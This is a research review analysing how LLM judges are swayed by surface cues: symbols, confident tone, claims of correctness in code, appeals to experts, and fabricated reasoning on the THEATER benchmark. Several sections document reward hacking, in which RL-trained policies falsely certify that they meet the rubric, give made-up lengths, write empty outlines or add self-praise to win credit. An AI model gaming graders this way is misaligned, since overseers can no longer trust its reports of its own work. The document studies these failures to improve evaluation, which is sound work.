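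Training on human preferences may have an effect like the tidying. Zhu and colleagues measured v_FP on GSM8K at each stage of Tulu3.1-8B's training. It was 71.7% after the model had learned from example answers and fell to 60.2% after direct preference optimization, which trains a model to produce the responses that raters prefer. They suggest that this stage makes all responses more fluent, including the wrong ones. But the model's accuracy also rose from 65.9% to 82.2% in this stage, so the remaining errors were probably on harder questions. On MATH500, v_FP fell only from 62.6% to 60.2%.

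### Formal notation

Notation could sway a judge independently of the steps it expresses. A wrong argument may look more rigorous in symbols than in plain words, much as the meaningless equation in Eriksson's experiment looked rigorous to many readers without mathematical training. The experiments above by Zhu and colleagues and by Stephan and colleagues cannot separate the effect of notation from those of length and fluency. The first tested a formal register that changed vocabulary and connectives but added no equations. The second counted part-of-speech sequences, which vary with length, topic and difficulty as well as with style.

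*BiasScope* offers indirect evidence that presentation matters a good deal when LLMs judge mathematics. Lai and colleagues tested seven open judges with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on pairs of responses, before and after a model rewrote the wrong response in each pair to appeal to a suspected bias, such as a preference for novelty. On mathematics questions, the rewriting raised the rate at which judges chose the wrong response from 32% to 43%. This 11-point rise was the largest among the four subjects tested; the average rise across all questions was 6.9 points. Lai and colleagues report that neither longer responses nor altered answers account for the effect.

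The true effect is probably smaller. The average includes only biases that raised a judge's error rate on this same set of questions, so it keeps those that raised it by luck and leaves out any that lowered it. It also pools many kinds of rewriting, so it doesn't isolate the effect of symbols.

A direct test would compare two versions of the same wrong solution, one in words and one in symbols, with the same length and the same error at the same step. A third version could add a correct but irrelevant equation, as Eriksson did with his abstracts. If judges accepted the symbolic version more often than the verbal one, the notation itself would be raising acceptance. If only the irrelevant equation raised acceptance, the judges would be responding to the presence of mathematics rather than to its use in the argument.

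Testing judges on proofs requires a different experimental design. Zhao and colleagues, Stephan and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues all used questions with a known correct answer, though the answers were often long in two of the datasets Zhao and colleagues used. A proof has no such answer, because the question already states what is to be proved and a flawed proof ends with the same line as a sound one. Removing the steps would leave nothing to grade, so the experiment has to compare a sound proof with a copy that has one broken step. False-positive rates measured on final answers don't apply to that task.

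## Claims that the answer has been checked or meets the requirements

A claim of self-verification, unlike a displayed derivation, usually gives a judge nothing to check. How far the judge should trust the claim depends on how reliable its source is, and the source is the policy whose work the judge is grading.

Like a derivation, a claim is evidence of correctness only if it appears more often in correct responses than in wrong ones. That could be true of a model that tends to write "I checked this" after a real check. But a policy can add a one-sentence claim to any response. Suppose, using invented figures, that a judge accepts 20% of wrong responses without a claim and 30% with one. The claim then adds 0.1 to the expected reward of a wrong response, so training will make such claims more common.

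A penalty for false claims could deter them, much as the risk of losing a reputation keeps many human witnesses honest. If the judge caught a quarter of the false claims and deducted more than 0.4 for each, making one would lower the score on average. But to catch a false claim, the judge has to work out that the answer is wrong, and if it can do that, it doesn't need the claim to grade the answer.

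### Why a claim can satisfy a rubric

Each criterion in a rubric describes something a good response does. A policy can earn credit by doing it or, if the judge is careless, by repeating the description. For example, a physics rubric might include the criterion "derives the partition function". (The partition function is a sum over all the states of a system, needed to calculate the probability of each state.) The sentence "the partition function is derived" contains no algebra, but it matches the criterion almost word for word, so a judge that looks for a passage with the same meaning will find one.

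Criteria that only require a response to state a fact are less vulnerable to empty claims than those that require a derivation, an explanation or a worked example. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) quotes a criterion that reads "States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy". A response that claims to state this fact has thereby stated it, but a response can mention a derivation without supplying one. The survey also points to criteria that reward advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a policy can satisfy by adding the same disclaimer to every response.

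Rubric judges often give credit for content that isn't there. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examined 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that all three members of the reference panel rejected, using GPT-5.4 to describe the error in each. In 34.6% of the cases, the judge treated something absent or unstated as present. In another 21.1%, it checked only that the response was on the right topic. A claim of compliance could easily cause both errors, since it names the topic and leaves the judge to infer the rest. However, the study did not analyze such claims separately, so these percentages describe over-crediting in general.

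Weaker judges made such errors much more often. On science questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave credit that the panel's majority refused in 31.0% of its marks, and refused credit that the majority gave in only 1.5%. GPT-4o-mini gave unjustified credit in 19.8% of its marks, and GPT-5 did so in 4.1%.

### A policy that certified its own answers

The best-documented case of a policy learning to make such claims comes from *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which compares two ways of preparing a policy for reinforcement learning (RL) with a rubric. Its science experiments trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 28,918 questions, each with its own rubric. The teacher model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had access to the rubrics.

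In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the teacher wrote four answers to each question and the policy learned to imitate them. In on-policy distillation (OPD), the policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each token. Both policies then went through reinforcement learning with GRPO, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The science rubrics had only positive weights, so the reward was the weighted share of criteria met, as in Gunjal and colleagues' work.

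The judge received the conversation and the numbered criteria, and returned only "true" or "false" for each. The prompt did not require it to find the passage that met a criterion.

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, both policies scored highly. Wang and colleagues then searched the responses for mentions of the rubric or claims that the response was correct, well structured or long enough. They had the judge regrade the flagged responses under stricter instructions.

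| | SFT, then RL | OPD, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged for such claims | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Mean score, original grading | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Mean score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

One task was to derive the partition function, and the probability of each arrangement, for particles that must stay a minimum distance apart. The SFT policy's response said that a count of the arrangements "is first presented" and that the partition function and the final distribution follow. It also described itself as factual, clearly labelled and at least 7,000 words long, and said, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it 1.000. The length claim was almost certainly false, because the judge's input could hold only 8,192 tokens and 7,000 English words usually need more than that. The count itself would have taken one line. If N particles sit on M sites in a row, and neighbours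 must be more than D sites apart, the number of arrangements is the number of ways to choose N items from M − (N − 1)D.

The OPD policy's response to the same question included the partition function Z as a sum over the allowed arrangements, the spacing condition, and the probability of an arrangement with energy E as e^(−βE)/Z, where β depends on the temperature. The judge gave it 0.648. That may be fair, since writing down the sum is only the start of a derivation, but if this response earns 0.648, full marks for the other response cannot be justified.

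By this stage, for 41.2% of the questions, the judge was also giving full credit to all eight responses in the SFT policy's group, so only other reward terms, such as a penalty for excessive length, could still separate them.

### What the second grading can establish

The stricter prompt told the judge not to give credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone, and to support each content criterion it marked as met with a quotation from the response. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer.

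The judge's new verdicts lowered the SFT policy's mean score from 0.830 to 0.422, and the check on quotations lowered it to 0.404. These means cover 4,096 responses, but the judge regraded only the 3,082 that were flagged. The flagged responses must therefore have lost about 0.57 each on average, so their new mean is at most 0.43.

About 96% of the fall came from the judge's own second verdicts. Qwen3-32B could apparently tell a claim from a derivation once the prompt required it to, so the original failure was due in good part to the instructions. But the new prompt both warned the judge about claims and made it quote evidence, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

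The comparison with the OPD policy is weaker than it looks. Responses without a flagged phrase kept their original scores. Only 1.7% of the OPD policy's responses were flagged, so its mean could have fallen by at most 0.017, and it fell by 0.005. The figure of 0.889 therefore shows mainly that the policy seldom used the listed phrases, and is little evidence of whether the other 98.3% of its responses deserved their scores. Regrading a random sample of unflagged responses from both policies would have tested this.

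Using the same model for both gradings is another limitation. If Qwen3-32B cannot follow a derivation, it may quote a faulty one as evidence, and a warned judge may also withdraw credit from sound work. *MetaRubric* avoids part of this problem by tracking Vacuous Credit, a quantity for which a stronger model audits the evidence in the responses.

Wang and colleagues also used a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, to grade every response to 500 held-out science questions. It too had to quote its evidence, and a program checked the quotations. This time the gap was much smaller. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the policy trained with SFT and then RL scored 0.815, and the one trained with OPD and then RL scored 0.829. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.682 and 0.735. GPT-4o-mini's instructions may explain part of the difference, since they allowed it to withdraw credit only when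 it was highly confident that a claim had replaced the content. The two comparisons may also use policies from different points in training. It is therefore uncertain how much the original scores were inflated, though the response about the partition function leaves little doubt that there was some inflation.

### Where the claims may have come from

Wang and colleagues suspect that the SFT policy picked up the habit from its teacher. The teacher's instructions included the rubric and told it to maximise the score but not to mention the rubric or the scoring. It may still have added claims that its answers were complete or well organised. The policy would then have learned to make such claims, and reinforcement learning would have made them more common each time the judge took them as evidence. In the OPD runs, the policy never had to reproduce a whole teacher answer, so it may have learned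 fewer of these phrases.

This explanation is plausible, but Wang and colleagues offer it only as a possibility. Researchers could first test it by counting the claims in the teacher's answers, though removing the claims and repeating the training would be a better test.

In a second run, the teacher's instructions asked for a complete answer based on the rubric and no longer mentioned maximising a score. Reinforcement learning still led the SFT policy to an empty form of response, this time an outline of what an answer should contain. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, the policy told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the effects on performance but did neither itself, and the judge gave the response 30 points out of 30.

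Wang and colleagues looked for such outlines by flagging responses with at least five bullet points that began with instructions such as "Discuss" or "Provide". This rule can also flag legitimate advice. After 896 steps, it flagged 42.6% of the SFT policy's responses, and regrading lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362. It flagged few of the OPD policy's responses.

The new instructions may have removed one habit, but the judge still accepted a description of the content in place of the content. The empty form a policy settles on probably depends on what it already tends to write, which is why exposure is calculated as the policy's propensity for a pattern times the judge's false-positive rate.

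### Self-praise in instruction following

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, had encountered similar claims while training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Their reward was 1 if the judge marked every criterion in the rubric as met, and 0 otherwise. Early in the work, the model began to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" When a response fails only one criterion, such a remark can raise the reward from 0 to 1 by persuading the judge that the criterion is met.

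He et al. took two measures. They trained the judge, also a Llama 4 Maverick model, on verdicts by human experts. Its agreement with experts rose from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728. F1 combines the share of the judge's positive marks that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 on the same test. They also added two criteria to every rubric: the response had to be free of artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation, and its last sentence had to be complete.

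He and colleagues report that the added criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments. They support this by comparing example responses but give no rates, so it is unclear how common the self-praise was before or after the change.

In one example, a teacher asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class, with fruit or vegetables in about half of them. The policy trained without the added criteria followed most of its jokes with a note on the requirements they met, then wrote that about half of the jokes mentioned fruit or vegetables, when four of the five did. The policy trained with the added criteria wrote only the jokes, but all five mentioned fruit or vegetables. So the added criteria removed a false claim from the response without making the policy follow the instruction any better.

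The all-or-nothing reward probably helped the new criteria work, because a response that failed the test for self-evaluation lost the whole reward. In a weighted rubric with 20 equal criteria, the same failure would lower the score by only 5%, and self-praise that won over the judge on two other criteria would still produce a net gain. The penalty applies to true and false claims alike, so the judge doesn't have to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini gentler instructions, under which a self-certifying sentence should not cancel real evidence elsewhere. If the judge follows them, the claim doesn't change the score.

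After the full training procedure, the policy's score did rise from 51.4% to 58.1% on the AdvancedIF benchmark and from 37.4% to 40.3% on another test of long conversations, both with o3-mini as the judge. On IFEval, where a program can check whether instructions were followed, the score went from 89.9% to 90.0%. A gain there would have been stronger evidence because self-praise can't sway a program, but IFEval had little room for improvement. A stronger judge may not remove the incentive for self-praise, since policies trained against reasoning judges have also learned to write favourable self-assessments.

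### "Correct code" and expert authors

In these training runs, the claims came with other changes in the responses. Adding a claim to a fixed response can isolate its effect and separate it from the effect of authority, meaning a statement about who wrote or approved the work. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did this with programs in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 beginner-level contest problems and one correct and one incorrect human solution to each. They removed all comments from the programs, then added one of their own. One version began with the comment "correct code". Another began with a comment, chosen at random from ten templates, implying that an expert had written the program.

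The judges saw the problem and the program but had no reference solution or test results, and the prompt asked them to reason before giving a verdict. The table gives acceptance rates in percent, calculated from Moon and colleagues' results for C++, Python, Java and JavaScript, weighting each language equally.

| Judge | Wrong code, no comment | Wrong code, "correct code" | Wrong code, expert author | Correct code, no comment | Correct code, "correct code" |
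|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.6 | 51.2 | 41.9 | 86.2 | 92.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 79.3 | 87.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.6 | 37.1 | 19.9 | 64.6 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.3 | 44.5 | 19.7 | 51.8 | 79.9 |

The two-word claim raised the false-positive rate by 10 to 23 points. Crediting an expert raised it by about 2 points for GPT-4o, hardly changed it for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and slightly lowered it for the other two. Moon and colleagues' example of the problem is an expert comment that reverses a verdict on a program for counting primes, but on average the expert comment had little effect on these judges.

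Accuracy alone would again not have shown the effect, because the claim also led both judges to accept correct programs that they had been rejecting. Across correct and wrong programs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 72% of the time with or without the claim, and Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 65% to 68% with it.

The judges did react to signs that the author lacked authority. When a comment implied that a beginner had written the program, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only 52.5% of correct programs, a drop of 12 points. Perhaps the judges already treat an ordinary program as the work of a competent author, so crediting an expert changes little, but Moon and colleagues did not test this. They also used only one wording for the claim of correctness, and Zhao and colleagues found with reasoning openers that judges can react very differently to phrases with the same meaning.

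Asking the judge to write test cases and assess the program against them helped a little. For Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python programs, the claim raised the false-positive rate by 6.7 points with this prompt and by 11.7 with the ordinary one. But the new prompt also lowered the judge's acceptance of correct programs from 79.7% to 63.8% when no comment was added, a larger loss in accuracy than the gain on wrong programs.

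### Persuasive phrases in mathematical grading

The effects in mathematics were smaller. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write faulty solutions to questions from six mathematics test sets, and people checked the results. Fourteen judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without phrases that used seven kinds of persuasion. The phrase closest to a claim of checking was "A mathematics expert validated this response thoroughly." Hwang and colleagues classify it as authority, but it combines an appeal to an expert with a claim of checking, so this experiment can't separate their effects.

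In the detailed results for four judges, the appeals to an expert raised the average score in 18 of the 24 combinations of judge and test set and lowered it in the other six. The average rise was 2.49% in those 18 combinations and about 1.5% over all 24. Scores rose by 4.6% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four judges, and by about 1% with the two Qwen2.5 models, but fell by about 1% with GPT-4o. Phrases telling the judge that it had approved similar reasoning in the past had a larger effect, about 3.2% over all 24 combinations.

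A rise of 1.5% on a score of 3.5 is only about 0.05 points. The judges' ordinary leniency was a much bigger problem, because they gave these faulty solutions averages of 2.6 to 4.4 out of 5 without any added phrase, though some of that may be deserved partial credit. The percentage rises in score are not comparable with the results for code, which are changes in the share of programs accepted. A small rise in an average score can still change which response wins. When Qwen2.5-14B compared pairs of solutions to 100 questions, adding an appeal to an expert to one side raised that side's wins from 36% to 41%, mostly by turning ties into wins. With so few questions, chance could explain a change of that size.

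Some newer judges penalise such appeals. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, raised its scores by 3.0% on one of Hwang and colleagues' two test sets and lowered them by 5.8% on the other. Lukassen and colleagues tested authority by attaching citations to one response in a pair. The judges from 2026 did better when the citation was on the worse response (a median of 0.89) than when it was on the better one (0.31), which suggests a bias against the citation. This doesn't show that they would also discount a plain claim of correctness, which Moon and colleagues found to be the stronger cue in code.

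### Confident and hesitant wording

An assertive tone can also imply that a response is correct. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested this by making one of two candidate responses more assertive. With an ordinary judging prompt, this shifted the probability of the outcome by 0.04 to 0.11, depending on the judge. The SCoT protocol increased the shift to between 0.08 and 0.14, which the paper attributes to criteria such as fluency and authority that reward an assertive tone. The PBP protocol reduced it to 0.02 or less. The prompt and procedure can therefore matter about as much as the choice of judge. In agent tasks, *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that judges overestimated success rates by about 20 points when an agent described its work confidently.

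Judges can favour confident answers by penalising expressions of doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested phrases that express certainty or doubt without changing whether the answer is correct. Most of the judges were biased against both, but more strongly against doubt. A policy trained against such a judge could raise its reward by leaving out honest caveats. A search for boastful phrases, like the one Wang and colleagues used to flag responses, would not detect that change.

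## Whether judges that reason resist the cues

A reasoning judge writes out extended thinking before it gives a verdict. Announcements and claims of checking should have no effect on that verdict if three premises hold: the judge uses its thinking to check the steps of a response, checking exposes the error in a wrong response, and the verdict follows what the check found.

Any of these premises could fail. A judge might spend its thinking on which response sounds more helpful, accept a faulty step after reading it, or reach a verdict for a reason that never appears in its thinking. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model o1 accepted fewer empty responses than GPT-4o did. That gives some grounds for hope, but empty responses have no steps to check, so the result doesn't show whether o1 would catch a faulty step.

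### The THEATER benchmark

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, built the THEATER benchmark to compare reasoning and non-reasoning judges. The ten reasoning models they tested were OpenAI's o1-mini, o1, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller versions of it, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The seven non-reasoning models were GPT-4o, the chat version of GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The GPT-5 models are the newest and date from August 2025, so the results may not apply to judges released since.

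Each judge chose the better of two options without a reference answer. The eight datasets supplied 100 pairs each. Four contain pairs of responses with the preferred one labeled. The other four cover mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, and come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. For these, Wang, Tang and colleagues paired the correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one. They call the preference datasets subjective, but the term fits loosely because one of them (Truthy-DPO) contains responses evaluated for factual accuracy and another contains programs.

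The benchmark has two groups of cues. The short cues are "wait wait", "Let me think." and "However, on the second thought." They stand between the two options and, like reasoning openers, suggest thought without containing any. The fabricated reasoning comes after both options and always supports the wrong one. It takes one of three forms:

- Shallow reasoning is a one-line endorsement, such as a statement that most experts agree.
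- Deep reasoning is an argument of two to four short sentences.
- Fake reflection starts from a first impression, often the right answer, and then talks itself into the wrong one.

Claude 3.5, which was not among the judges, wrote the cues.

### Short cues between two options

Wang, Tang and colleagues report that the short cues lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 points in the worst preference cases and by 2 to 9 points on the factual datasets. On the preference datasets, o1's accuracy fell from 79% to 65%. They conclude that non-reasoning judges are generally more robust than reasoning judges.

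Their own averages support a different conclusion. The table gives the average drop in accuracy across the three cues, in points, and the robustness rate, in percent. The drops are calculated from the accuracies they report with and without a cue.

| Dataset | Drop, non-reasoning judges | Drop, reasoning judges | Robustness, non-reasoning judges | Robustness, reasoning judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
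| Emerton-DPO | 6.3 | 5.7 | 82 | 78 |
| Orca-DPO | 10.3 | 6.3 | 86 | 81 |
| Python-DPO | 3.3 | 2.3 | 88 | 85 |
| Truthy-DPO | 9.3 | 6.0 | 65 | 55 |
| Mathematics | 3.0 | 2.0 | 90 | 87 |
| Chemistry | 6.7 | 3.7 | 73 | 68 |
| History | 3.0 | 2.7 | 92 | 88 |
| Psychology | 1.3 | 2.0 | 95 | 92 |

Some of these drops are smaller than the averages Wang, Tang and colleagues report. For non-reasoning judges on Truthy-DPO, they report an average drop of 14 points, but accuracy fell from 65% without a cue to 57%, 56% and 54% with the three cues, an average drop of about 9 points.

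Reasoning judges lost less accuracy than non-reasoning judges on every dataset except psychology. This may be partly because they started with lower accuracy on all eight datasets, and a judge closer to the 50% expected from guessing has less accuracy to lose. Only the robustness rate favours the non-reasoning judges, and chance may explain that. All the judges ran at a temperature of 0.7, so their output can vary from run to run, and Wang, Tang and colleagues report no consistency rate to show how often verdicts change without a cue.

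Their figures allow a rough estimate of how many changed verdicts random variation could explain. With two options, every change goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Reasoning judges changed about 45 of every 100 verdicts on Truthy-DPO, while accuracy fell by only 6 points, so about 25 or 26 verdicts went from right to wrong and 19 or 20 went the other way. Random variation produces equal numbers in both directions on average, so it could account for about 39 of the 45 changes. For the non-reasoning judges, it could account for about 26 of 35. That leaves about 6 changes per 100 verdicts for the reasoning judges and 9 for the non-reasoning judges, so by this estimate the reasoning judges resisted the cues slightly better.

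A smaller experiment on history questions looks worse for reasoning judges. With "let me think" between the options, o1-mini's accuracy fell from 77% to 67%, while GPT-4o's fell by one point and 1% of its verdicts changed. However, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose by 4 points, and with 100 questions per judge, changes of a few points can easily be due to chance. The figures for o1 are also inconsistent, because its 6-point drop in accuracy requires at least 6 changed verdicts in 100, but its robustness rate of 96% implies only 4.

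The short-cue results are harder to interpret because the wrong option always came second. A drop in accuracy could mean that the cue draws judges to whatever follows it, as Wang, Tang and colleagues believe, or that it distracts them and moves them closer to guessing. Putting the correct option second would distinguish these explanations, because accuracy would rise if the cue draws judges to the second option but still fall if it distracts them.

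The cues are also not part of either response. A policy can write only inside its own response, and if it ended that response with "let me think", any bias towards the text that follows would help the competing response. If the judge scores one response at a time, there is no second response for the cue to favour. The short-cue results are therefore weak evidence of how much reward an opener would earn in training.

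### Fabricated arguments for the wrong option

The fabricated reasoning lowered accuracy more than the short cues did. The table shows accuracy in percent on the two datasets for which Wang, Tang and colleagues give detailed results. The options were in random order in the fabricated-reasoning experiment, but the figures without a cue come from the short-cue experiment, where the wrong option was always second. Comparisons with those figures are therefore approximate.

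| Dataset and judges | No cue | One-line endorsement | Multi-step argument | Fake reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthy-DPO, non-reasoning | 65 | 49 | 60 | 56 |
| Truthy-DPO, reasoning | 63 | 44 | 60 | 53 |
| Chemistry, non-reasoning | 78 | 42 | 43 | 39 |
| Chemistry, reasoning | 76 | 55 | 59 | 58 |

On Truthy-DPO, the endorsement was much more harmful than the argument. Wang, Tang and colleagues report the same pattern across the benchmark, with reasoning judges keeping only about 40% of their verdicts on preference tasks under an endorsement and 60% under fake reflection. They suggest that the reflective text contains signs of self-checking that weaken the misleading cue. Alternatively, a longer argument may give the judge steps to test and disagree with, which an endorsement lacks. On chemistry, though, the three forms were about equally harmful. Non-reasoning judges did worse than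 guessing there, so they were often following the cue. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, was right only 5% of the time under fake reflection.

The averages suggest that reasoning helps on factual questions and slightly hurts on preferences, as Wang, Tang and colleagues conclude. But the two groups contain different models, and the non-reasoning group includes several small ones. For a fairer comparison, the table pairs each reasoning judge with a non-reasoning model from the same developer, of similar size or generation where possible. It averages accuracy over the three kinds of fabricated reasoning.

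| Non-reasoning judge | Reasoning judge | Truthy-DPO, non-reasoning | Truthy-DPO, reasoning | Chemistry, non-reasoning | Chemistry, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 51 | 55 | 33 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 53 | 60 | 33 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | o1 | 66 | 48 | 67 | 52 |
| GPT-5 chat | GPT-5 | 60 | 70 | 65 | 62 |

DeepSeek-R1 did far better than DeepSeek-V3 on chemistry, but none of the other reasoning judges beat its non-reasoning counterpart there. On Truthy-DPO, where reasoning was expected to hurt, three of the four reasoning judges did better than their counterparts. The models in each pair differ in more than reasoning, and these figures don't show how well each would have done without a cue. Even so, they don't support a general rule that reasoning makes judges more resistant to cues on factual questions but less resistant on preference questions.

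Like the short cues, the fabricated arguments appear outside both responses. A judge might reasonably treat a remark placed after the options as information from whoever wrote the prompt, and give it more weight than the same words from a policy. The arguments are also short, and the instructions for writing them allowed weak logic. A full derivation with one hidden mistake would better test whether a judge checks steps.

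### False majorities and false experts

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, also compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges. It tested five judges on the same eight sources, but kept all ten answer options for the factual questions and averaged each result over three runs. One cue falsely stated that most people favoured a wrong answer, and another cited an authority in support of a wrong answer.

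Two pairs of judges help compare models that reason with models that don't. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 come from the same family, and R1-70B is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. Each column of the table gives the change in accuracy, in points, averaged over four datasets.

| Judge | False majority, preference datasets | False majority, factual datasets | False authority, factual datasets |
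|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −32.5 | −3.3 | −22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | −20.5 | −2.3 | −11.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −36.5 | +0.5 | −13.8 |
| R1-70B (reasoning) | −27.8 | −3.0 | −19.8 |
| GPT-4o | −7.3 | −1.0 | −6.5 |

Wang, Lou and colleagues write that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to false majorities, citing DeepSeek-R1's fall from 73% to 37% on Emerton-DPO. But on the same dataset, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 70% to 25% and Llama 3.3 from 75% to 19%. On the preference datasets, both reasoning judges lost less on average than their non-reasoning counterparts. Under false authority, DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3, but R1-70B did worse than Llama. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason, lost the least on the preference datasets and under false authority, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as whether it reasoned.

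In this study, Wang, Lou and colleagues also coined the term "superficial reflection bias" for a tendency to prefer an option that follows words suggesting deliberation. They had noticed that reasoning judges often preferred the later of two responses. They suspected that the judges treat earlier text as a train of thought and later text as its conclusion, as in the models' training data. When the researchers inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the responses, the DeepSeek models' preference for the later one grew.

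The position results cast doubt on the idea that reasoning causes the preference for the later response. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, showed the strongest preference. Over the four preference datasets, it was right 55% of the time when the better response came first and 89% when it came second, a gap of about 35 points. The gap was 11 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 for R1-70B. Wang, Lou and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3 shows the pattern too and suggest that the DeepSeek models share training data. The preference also matters for THEATER, because its short-cue tests always put the wrong option second.

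### What the judges wrote while thinking

Reasoning traces, the text of a model's thinking, show more directly whether a judge checks anything. OpenAI doesn't publish its models' traces, so Wang, Tang and colleagues took their examples from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They counted expressions of doubt and of confidence in each trace and concluded that short cues make judges more confident and weaken their reasoning.

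Their examples of short cues don't show this clearly. Asked whether the deep web (the part of the internet that search engines don't index) is mostly illegal, DeepSeek-R1 expressed less doubt when the prompt contained the "wait" cue, but its reasoning still pointed to the correct answer. QwQ-32B expressed doubt about the role of proteins four times without "Let me think" and once with it, but the two options had also swapped places between the traces, and it chose the correct one both times. In the third example, DeepSeek-R1 chose the first response even though the cue should have drawn it to the second. Two traces from the same model would differ somewhat at this temperature even with identical prompts, so a small drop in expressions of doubt is weak evidence that the cue had an effect.

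The traces for fabricated reasoning are more informative. In one, a user asks for the best nearby restaurant. One response offers to search if the user gives a location, and the other explains that an AI has no location. The prompt includes a claim that many experts prefer the first. DeepSeek-R1 repeats this claim, writes that it still has to reason for itself, finds merits in the first response, and then suggests that experts probably prefer it because it offers a solution. So the judge did consider the responses, but it also reasoned about why the endorsement might be right. The endorsement may not have decided the verdict, since DeepSeek-R1 had also chosen this response in the short-cue example, which had no endorsement.

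In another trace, QwQ-32B accepted a mistake that it was capable of catching. The task was to find phenol's standard Gibbs energy of formation, the free energy change when a compound forms from its elements under standard conditions. The calculation needs the entropy change during formation, but the fabricated reasoning multiplied the temperature by phenol's own entropy instead. It also arrived at −42 kJ/mol, which matched neither option. Without the fabricated reasoning, QwQ-32B had stated that it needed to convert the given heat of combustion into a heat of formation. With it, QwQ-32B correctly stated that it needed the entropy change for formation, but then multiplied phenol's own entropy by the temperature, wrote that this seemed consistent, and continued.

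Here the judge engaged with the steps and still missed the error. Wang, Tang and colleagues call such cases contamination, in which a judge absorbs outside text into its own reasoning, and they cite shared words and phrases as evidence. Shared wording alone is weak evidence, because a judge that checks an argument will naturally restate parts of it. In their example of a multi-step argument, DeepSeek-R1 repeated a sentence that only describes a standard method, combining chemical reactions so that the intermediate substances cancel out. The phenol trace is stronger evidence because QwQ-32B adopted a mistake.

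### Prompts that warn the judge

If reasoning judges can check but don't always do so, a better prompt might help. Wang, Tang and colleagues tested two prompts on Truthy-DPO and chemistry. In a targeted prompt, they told the judge to examine all the evidence, verify that its reasoning was consistent and not be swayed by elaborate but empty arguments. In a self-reflection prompt, they asked it to consider whether superficial features were influencing it and to revise its reasoning if so.

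With short cues on chemistry, the prompts raised the reasoning judges' accuracy by 4 to 10 points and changed the non-reasoning judges' accuracy by between −2 and +8 points. On Truthy-DPO, the prompts changed the reasoning judges' average by between −8 and +1 points. Wang, Tang and colleagues take the 8-point loss as a sign that reflection can make reasoning judges worse.

That loss comes entirely from o1-mini, whose accuracy with the reflective cue fell from 99% to 20% when the self-reflection prompt was added. The average of the other nine reasoning judges stayed at about 65%. The 99% is suspicious, because the next best judge scored 78%. The better response always came first in this test, so a judge that nearly always picked the first response would score that high without judging well.

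The gains on chemistry are also uncertain. Wang, Tang and colleagues report the accuracy of reasoning judges with short cues and no added prompt in two places, and the figures differ. With the reflective cue, they are 70% and 78% on chemistry, and 58% and 69% on Truthy-DPO. These differences are as large as most of the reported effects. The prompts may also have improved judging in general. With the "wait" cue and the self-reflection prompt, reasoning judges reached 87% on chemistry, above the 76% they had scored with no cue. Testing the prompts on pairs without cues would show how much of the gain comes from resisting the cues.

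Against fabricated reasoning, the targeted prompt raised accuracy on chemistry by 4 to 6 points for reasoning judges and 5 to 9 points for non-reasoning judges. This recovered only part of the loss, since reasoning judges still reached at most 64% accuracy. On Truthy-DPO with fake reflection, the same prompt lowered non-reasoning judges' accuracy by 12 points.

Wang, Lou and colleagues had better results with prompts. In one, the self-reflection prompt, they told the judge to check whether it was biased and adjust if so. On Truthy-DPO with a false majority, this raised accuracy by 7 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 17 for R1-70B. On chemistry questions with a false authority, it raised accuracy by an average of 16 points across all five judges. A prompt with a specific warning against popular opinion raised accuracy on Truthy-DPO by 19 points on average, and five worked examples of ignoring a false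 majority raised it by 27.

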